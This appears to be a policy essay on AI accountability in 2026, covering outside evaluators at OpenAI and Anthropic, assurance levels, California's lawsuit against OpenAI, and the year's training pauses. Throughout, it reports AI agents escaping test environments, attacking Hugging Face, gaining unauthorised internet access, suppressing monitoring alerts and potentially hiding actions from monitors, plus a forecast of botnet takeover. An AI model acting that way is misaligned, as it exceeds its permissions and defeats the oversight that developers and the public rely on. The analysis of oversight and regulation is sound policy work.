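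Transluce's own description confirms the critics' point that this isn't employee-like access. But a narrow investigation can still find something important. Zvi takes roughly this view, and is glad that OpenAI is working with credible partners although nobody forced it to. He also objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which may be the most important objection. SB 53 makes those commitments enforceable, so the state will have to look elsewhere for evidence of a breach.

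### Does Anthropic give evaluators more freedom?

Anthropic began with a broader arrangement for METR, which it announced on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

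Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. The day before the announcement, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. The company is creating three tiers of access. First-tier evaluators do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. The third tier, which includes METR, adds access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, a non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the first tier,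 so Anthropic could block publication of an unfavourable review of one of the gravest risks.

Anthropic also chooses its evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess and should be financially independent of it. The rule is sensible, but Anthropic decides who meets it. Days earlier, Reuters had reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic apparently became more flexible as the talks went on.

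### How much assurance does an evaluation give?

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI assurance levels, each indicating how confident an outsider can be in the auditors' conclusions. The levels would distinguish a report of no serious problems after a week of testing a chatbot from the same report after a year inside the company.

At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company chooses to share. At the second, they get more non-public information and look at the company's wider practices, so they can more easily notice when a safe product comes from a careless organisation. At higher levels, auditors depend less on the company's word. The fourth requires continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors, which might be necessary if rival countries had to trust each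 other's claims. The paper recommends the first level as a starting point and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top levels need technology that does not exist yet.

On this scale, OpenAI's pilots seem closest to the first level, while METR's work at Anthropic is nearer the second. Neither would reliably expose a developer determined to hide something. If the auditors hired under the Accord had to state which level they reached, readers could tell a thorough investigation from a brief inspection that came to a similar conclusion.

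### How did OpenAI's safety claims end up in court?

On the day OpenAI announced its evaluators, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It focuses on the July attack on Hugging Face and also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyber-attacks. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

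The caption of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still be part of the case, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices, which lets the state use it to pursue breaches of other laws. The Unfair Competition Law also bans unfair and fraudulent practices and lets a judge order a company to change its behaviour, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines. These differences may explain the attorney general's choice, and so may SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident.

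The case shows how a published safety claim can become evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. The state alleges that OpenAI instead ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. If a court accepts that OpenAI gave these assurances and that these events happened, the assurances were misleading.

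To prove a fraudulent practice under this law, the state generally has to show that the public was likely to be deceived, not that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone. This test is much easier to meet than the one that let the seller of Banbar escape in the 1930s. A company that had promised nothing would be harder to sue for deception, but it could still face a public nuisance claim.

OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. But the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, redacted messages and other material that was mostly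 public already.

Some of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own disclosures. The attorney general cites the company's disclosure in October that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and a later research paper in which it found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less. A legal duty to report incidents can counter that incentive, but only if it covers the incidents that matter and the penalty for failing to report is worse for the developer than the consequences of reporting.

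The company's newer promises could be tested in the same way. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and committed to more isolated test environments and stronger controls on its agents. If OpenAI breaks those commitments, they could be quoted in a future complaint. So could misleading statements about compliance with the Accord, even though the Accord has no penalties.

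The state is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be at most $400,000. But courts can count each misleading statement as a separate violation, which can make the total much larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

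The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state's request for an injunction could matter more, because a judge could order OpenAI to change how it trains and tests unreleased models.

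## Can rules on deployment replace limits on research?

The injunction California wants could reach models the public has never used. The 2023 proposal would instead have applied rules at deployment, in preference to limits on research. That preference makes sense only if harm arises mainly at deployment, if it can be detected in time and repaired, and if someone can make the company correct the fault.

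### Does the harm begin at deployment?

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI had not yet released one of the models involved, so a check at public release would have come too late. A rule on internal deployment might also have missed the agents, because OpenAI was still testing them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes that the attack hurt no one and did little economic damage. But he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is only a forecast from the head of a rival company, though he also admits to similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic.

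In another incident at OpenAI, in September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, though some of that activity may have been trivial.

Most documented harm to people, however, has come from systems in ordinary use. Davies and Smakman describe medical AI that denied care to minority patients, and public-service systems that falsely accused people of being in debt or led to wrongful arrests. They also cite a survey of 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2 per cent, or about 350 people, said they had been victims of computer-generated nude images. The tools used to make those images were already available.

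The public record probably exaggerates the difference. When a faulty system denies someone a benefit, that person can complain and journalists can find them, but an accident inside a laboratory may stay secret unless the developer or a victim discloses it. Counting incidents also ignores their severity, just as the Basel backtest counts a small excess loss the same as a ruinous one.

The FDA's first checkpoint for a new drug comes before human trials, not before laboratory research. This is reasonable because a chemical seldom reaches people outside the laboratory unless someone takes it there. An AI agent with a network connection can reach them during its first test, so the equivalent checkpoint would have to come earlier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants developers to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model, when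 they start using it internally, and before they release it.

### Could anyone detect the harm in time?

A drug trial can count heart attacks, and a bank can compare its forecast with the next day's losses. AI laws address risks such as mass-casualty attacks and loss of control, which have no agreed measure. If regulators wait for the 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's definition, they have already failed to prevent the disaster. They need an early measurement that predicts it, much like the surrogate endpoints in cancer trials. These endpoints have often misled regulators, even though researchers could eventually check them against patients' survival.

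*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, gives an example of how hard it is to measure the danger a chatbot adds. Newspapers had reported an exercise at MIT as evidence that chatbots could help amateurs cause a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia, so the exercise did not show how much danger the chatbots had added. Today's models are far more capable than the 2023 models they were writing about, but a test of a newer model still needs a comparison group that has only the internet and a library.

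OpenAI has proposed perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, as the nearest thing to an IQ score for models. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories' results are hard to compare because they calculate perplexity differently. Even with a common formula, perplexity would measure a model's ability but not how likely the model is to misuse that ability.

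Any agreed test may also go out of date quickly. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) point out in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that ChatGPT changed its underlying model and then gained the ability to handle images in less than a year. An audit standard written for the first version would have been inadequate by the end of 2023. They want a permanent board to keep revising the standards, and they want auditors to examine how a company develops its models as well as the finished product.

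Other industries also face fast-changing risks. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) notes that financial firms can lose millions in seconds, and that cybersecurity teams also face deliberate opponents. AI developers could learn from both. But a trading firm can use market prices to measure how much it has lost, while an AI developer would have no comparable way to measure how close it had come to losing control of a model.

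Rare failures are difficult to rule out even with a good test. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without a dangerous failure. The tester can be 95 per cent confident that the agent fails on fewer than about 3 tasks in 1,000. If customers give it a million tasks a day, there could still be almost 3,000 dangerous failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in the test as in use, and some agents may not.

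Hugging Face detected the attack in July, but a less capable victim might have missed it. In October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Detection after release looks much more promising for a biased hiring tool, whose decisions leave records that an auditor can count, than for an agent that can interfere with its records.

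### Could people repair the damage?

Other sectors mostly tightened their rules after disasters. The poisonous sulfanilamide elixir led to safety reviews for medicines, and Enron's collapse led to inspections of auditors. In each case the victims suffered terribly, but the rest of society recovered and passed a better law. This record provides no evidence of what would happen after a disaster from which society could not recover, because no sector in the comparison has had one.

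The history is therefore a weak argument for waiting. Davies and Smakman, who found the same pattern in British regulation, conclude that governments should set up AI regulators in advance and adjust their powers as evidence arrives. Slow lawmaking is another problem. The United States did not require proof that drugs were safe before sale until 32 years after its first drug law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree.

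The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more confident that society can adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They oppose restricting who can develop powerful AI, because they think such restrictions are hard to enforce and would concentrate the technology in a few companies, where one failure could do more damage. They prefer resilience, meaning measures that help society cope with failures, such as stronger cyber defences, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

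OpenAI's own tests give some support to this view. During the September pause, the company had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that many web programs use, and Brotli's developers released corrected versions after OpenAI reported it. The skills that make agents dangerous had helped to protect other people. But the discovery also shows that resilience can be fragile. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without realising that it was a security risk, and had not released a new version.

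Slow adoption offers less protection against accidents during development. A hospital's caution limits the harm that a medical AI can do to its patients, but the July agents reached an outside company though no customer had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that stronger isolation might have contained the agents, and that the damage was small. The disagreement is largely about whether an unreleased system could do irreversible damage. The July attack proves that such a system can reach outsiders, but not that it could do damage of that kind.

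Some repairs are also harder for AI than for medicines. A drug company can recall unsold pills, but a developer cannot recall copies of a model that have been stolen or published for download.

### Could a regulator force a correction?

Three comparisons with other sectors suggest that a regulator could, but only with powers and staff that few governments yet have for AI.

Davies and Smakman compared British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions in case studies that drew on interviews and workshops with specialists. They conclude that an AI regulator needs independence, legal powers and enough money to use them. They do not think voluntary schemes can replace a public regulator, and they want regulators or independent bodies, not the companies, to lead the development of tests. They also warn against giving a safety regulator a second duty to promote innovation or growth,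 because in the sectors they studied such duties could compromise safety without much benefit to the public.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, examined nine audit regimes, mostly American, to see who does the checking. Public bodies write the tests, gather evidence and judge the results for aircraft, while private auditors do most of this for radio devices under government supervision. Governments were more involved where the information was sensitive, checking was expensive, the risks were uncertain and failures could badly hurt outsiders.

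Advanced AI has all four features, so Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the tests most important to safety, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors, supervised by public bodies, could review a company's security and management. By a rough estimate, the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff for this, funded partly by fees on the industry. The study describes how governments divide the work but does not measure which arrangement prevents more harm.

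Guha and colleagues doubted that the US government was ready. They include Daniel Ho and Rishi Bommasani, who both later worked on California's AI policy report. They assessed four proposals and found problems with each:

- **Disclosure** may require information that nobody can collect, or that an agency lacks the expertise to check.
- **Registration** needs a rule for which models to include, and that rule may not match the danger.
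- **Licensing** needs a standard of safety that works across many uses, and it may protect established companies from competitors.
- **Auditing** may work, but it is expensive, and auditors' independence is hard to secure.

No federal agency was well placed or well funded enough to audit AI when they wrote. They cautioned against heavy regulation of AI as a whole and against creating a single new super-agency. They recommended reports of adverse events and better oversight of private auditors.

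The studies disagree less than they first appear to. Stein and colleagues describe the capacity a government should build, while Guha and colleagues warn against passing laws as if that capacity already existed. Rules on deployment do not remove the need for it, because a regulator without the staff to judge a training run will also struggle to judge a finished model.

### What did OpenAI and Anthropic stop in 2026?

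Two leading developers halted some of their own research in 2026.

| Company and month | What it stopped | Reason it gave | Who could end the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some frontier training | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | OpenAI, which resumed on 1 October |
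| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model, until at least January | It wanted stronger safety and security first | Anthropic |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety in August. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported Anthropic's delay, which applies to pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities.

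Anthropic's delay will last at least six weeks, and Amodei says that no safety incident caused it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the lost time. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on security by January.

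A six-week pause in development may not slow Anthropic much. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's claim that the company was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. At that speed, a year with a complete six-week stop would still produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate.

### What does Amodei mean by pacing?

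In his September essay, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, but said this does not mean halting training or technical progress. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have done so. His plan has three parts: evaluators embedded in every leading company, common safety standards and limits on speed among democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

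He still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little about how to control later ones. Now, he argues, there is plenty to study, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument depends on researchers using the time for safety. It also conflicts with Rosman's fear that people might have only one chance to get something right, because nobody can know in advance whether the useful time to slow down has already passed.

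Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) again called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but outlined a law that would reach well into research. Licensed outsiders or government agencies would test the models. Diario TI reports that the law would let regulators block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait.

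OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say developers should have to prove that their safeguards work before they build models above a given level of ability. According to UA.News, they did not specify the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. Amodei was much clearer about enforcement, but he left an agency to set the thresholds.

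### Did disclosure help to bring the pauses about?

Disclosure influenced Amodei, by his own account. He named the July attack as one of two developments that had convinced him, and linked to METR's published investigation of it. Without such reports, Amodei, who runs a competing company, would have known far less about what happened. The other development was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, which he could observe at Anthropic without anyone else's disclosure.

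The effect on OpenAI is harder to judge, because once the company had traced the attack to its own agents, it had a strong reason to stop and improve its defences even if the public never found out. Publicity may have made the pause longer or more visible. The threat of lawsuits and new laws may have mattered too, and nobody has separated the effects of these influences.

Money may also have affected the companies' decisions. Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, cited by UA.News, argues that slower progress suits the laboratories because each new model costs much more than the last and investors want to see a route to profit. Anthropic went public eleven days before it announced its delay. These financial pressures do not make its safety concerns insincere, but they are a reason not to attribute the whole decision to transparency.

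### Is a pause an alternative to accountability?

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause that would have applied to every laboratory for a fixed period, regardless of what anyone found in its models. A halt can instead depend on evidence about one company's product, as the FDA's clinical holds on drug trials do.

Alaga and Schuett describe a similar scheme for AI in *Coordinated pausing*. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails these tests, its developer stops certain research and notifies the other developers, which also stop related work. The developers then study the danger, add safeguards and resume only after meeting a safety threshold. The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor or the law.

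In the legal version, a halt is one of the sanctions used to enforce accountability. It also depends on the other accountability tools, because without a credible evaluation nobody would know when to stop or when it was safe to restart. Luccioni asked for audits with consequences, and an order to stop a training run would be one. "Rather than halting research" therefore makes sense as an objection to the letter's blanket pause, but it would make little sense as a rule for a regulator that had found a serious danger in one company's training.

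People still disagree about what to do when the evidence is missing or unclear. The FDA lets a drug trial begin unless it objects, but demands proof before the drug can be sold. There is no reliable test for loss of control, so requiring proof of safety before training could ban it indefinitely, while allowing training until someone proves it dangerous might not limit it at all. Amodei's waiting period is a compromise, since it gives people time to look for problems without requiring proof of safety.

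The 2026 pauses were not sanctions in this sense, because the companies imposed them on themselves. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood said they had not verified its fixes for the weaknesses they had found. Under a clinical hold, the FDA, not the company, decides whether the fixes are good enough.

### What are the objections to pauses?

#### Enforcement

A company that pauses alone cannot be sure that anyone else will. OpenAI wrote that its September pause hurt its competitive position and that it did not know what standards its rivals followed. A law would bind every company in one country, but not those abroad. Amodei wants to slow down without letting China take the lead, so he combines his plan with export controls on advanced chips, and he admits that verifying an international agreement would be difficult.

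Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as forbidden research. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during its delay, and some of them may improve the next model. A regulator could probably detect one huge training run more easily than a series of small ones, which gives companies a reason to split up their training.

#### Competition

If rival companies agree among themselves to slow down, they may break competition law. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A slowdown required by law would avoid this problem, but it could favour large companies, which can more easily afford to comply. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's plan would crush small competitors and questions the independence of his preferred evaluators. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture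 $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which, if true, means the evaluator is paid by the company it evaluates.

Amodei says his rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Since he has not defined the frontier, small developers cannot yet tell whether the rules would cover them. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is the usual regulatory capture, in which an industry writes its own rules in private, because the argument over AI is public. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects the call to slow down, but his company sells the chips used to train the models, so he has an interest in the outcome too.

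#### Lost benefits

Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a long general pause would harm many patients, who would be as hard to identify as those who die waiting for a slow drug approval.

The loss from a pause depends heavily on what stops and for how long. Anthropic's delay affects one future model, and hospitals and researchers can keep using the models already on sale. If the whole industry paused for several years, society would lose far more. The benefits are also uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.
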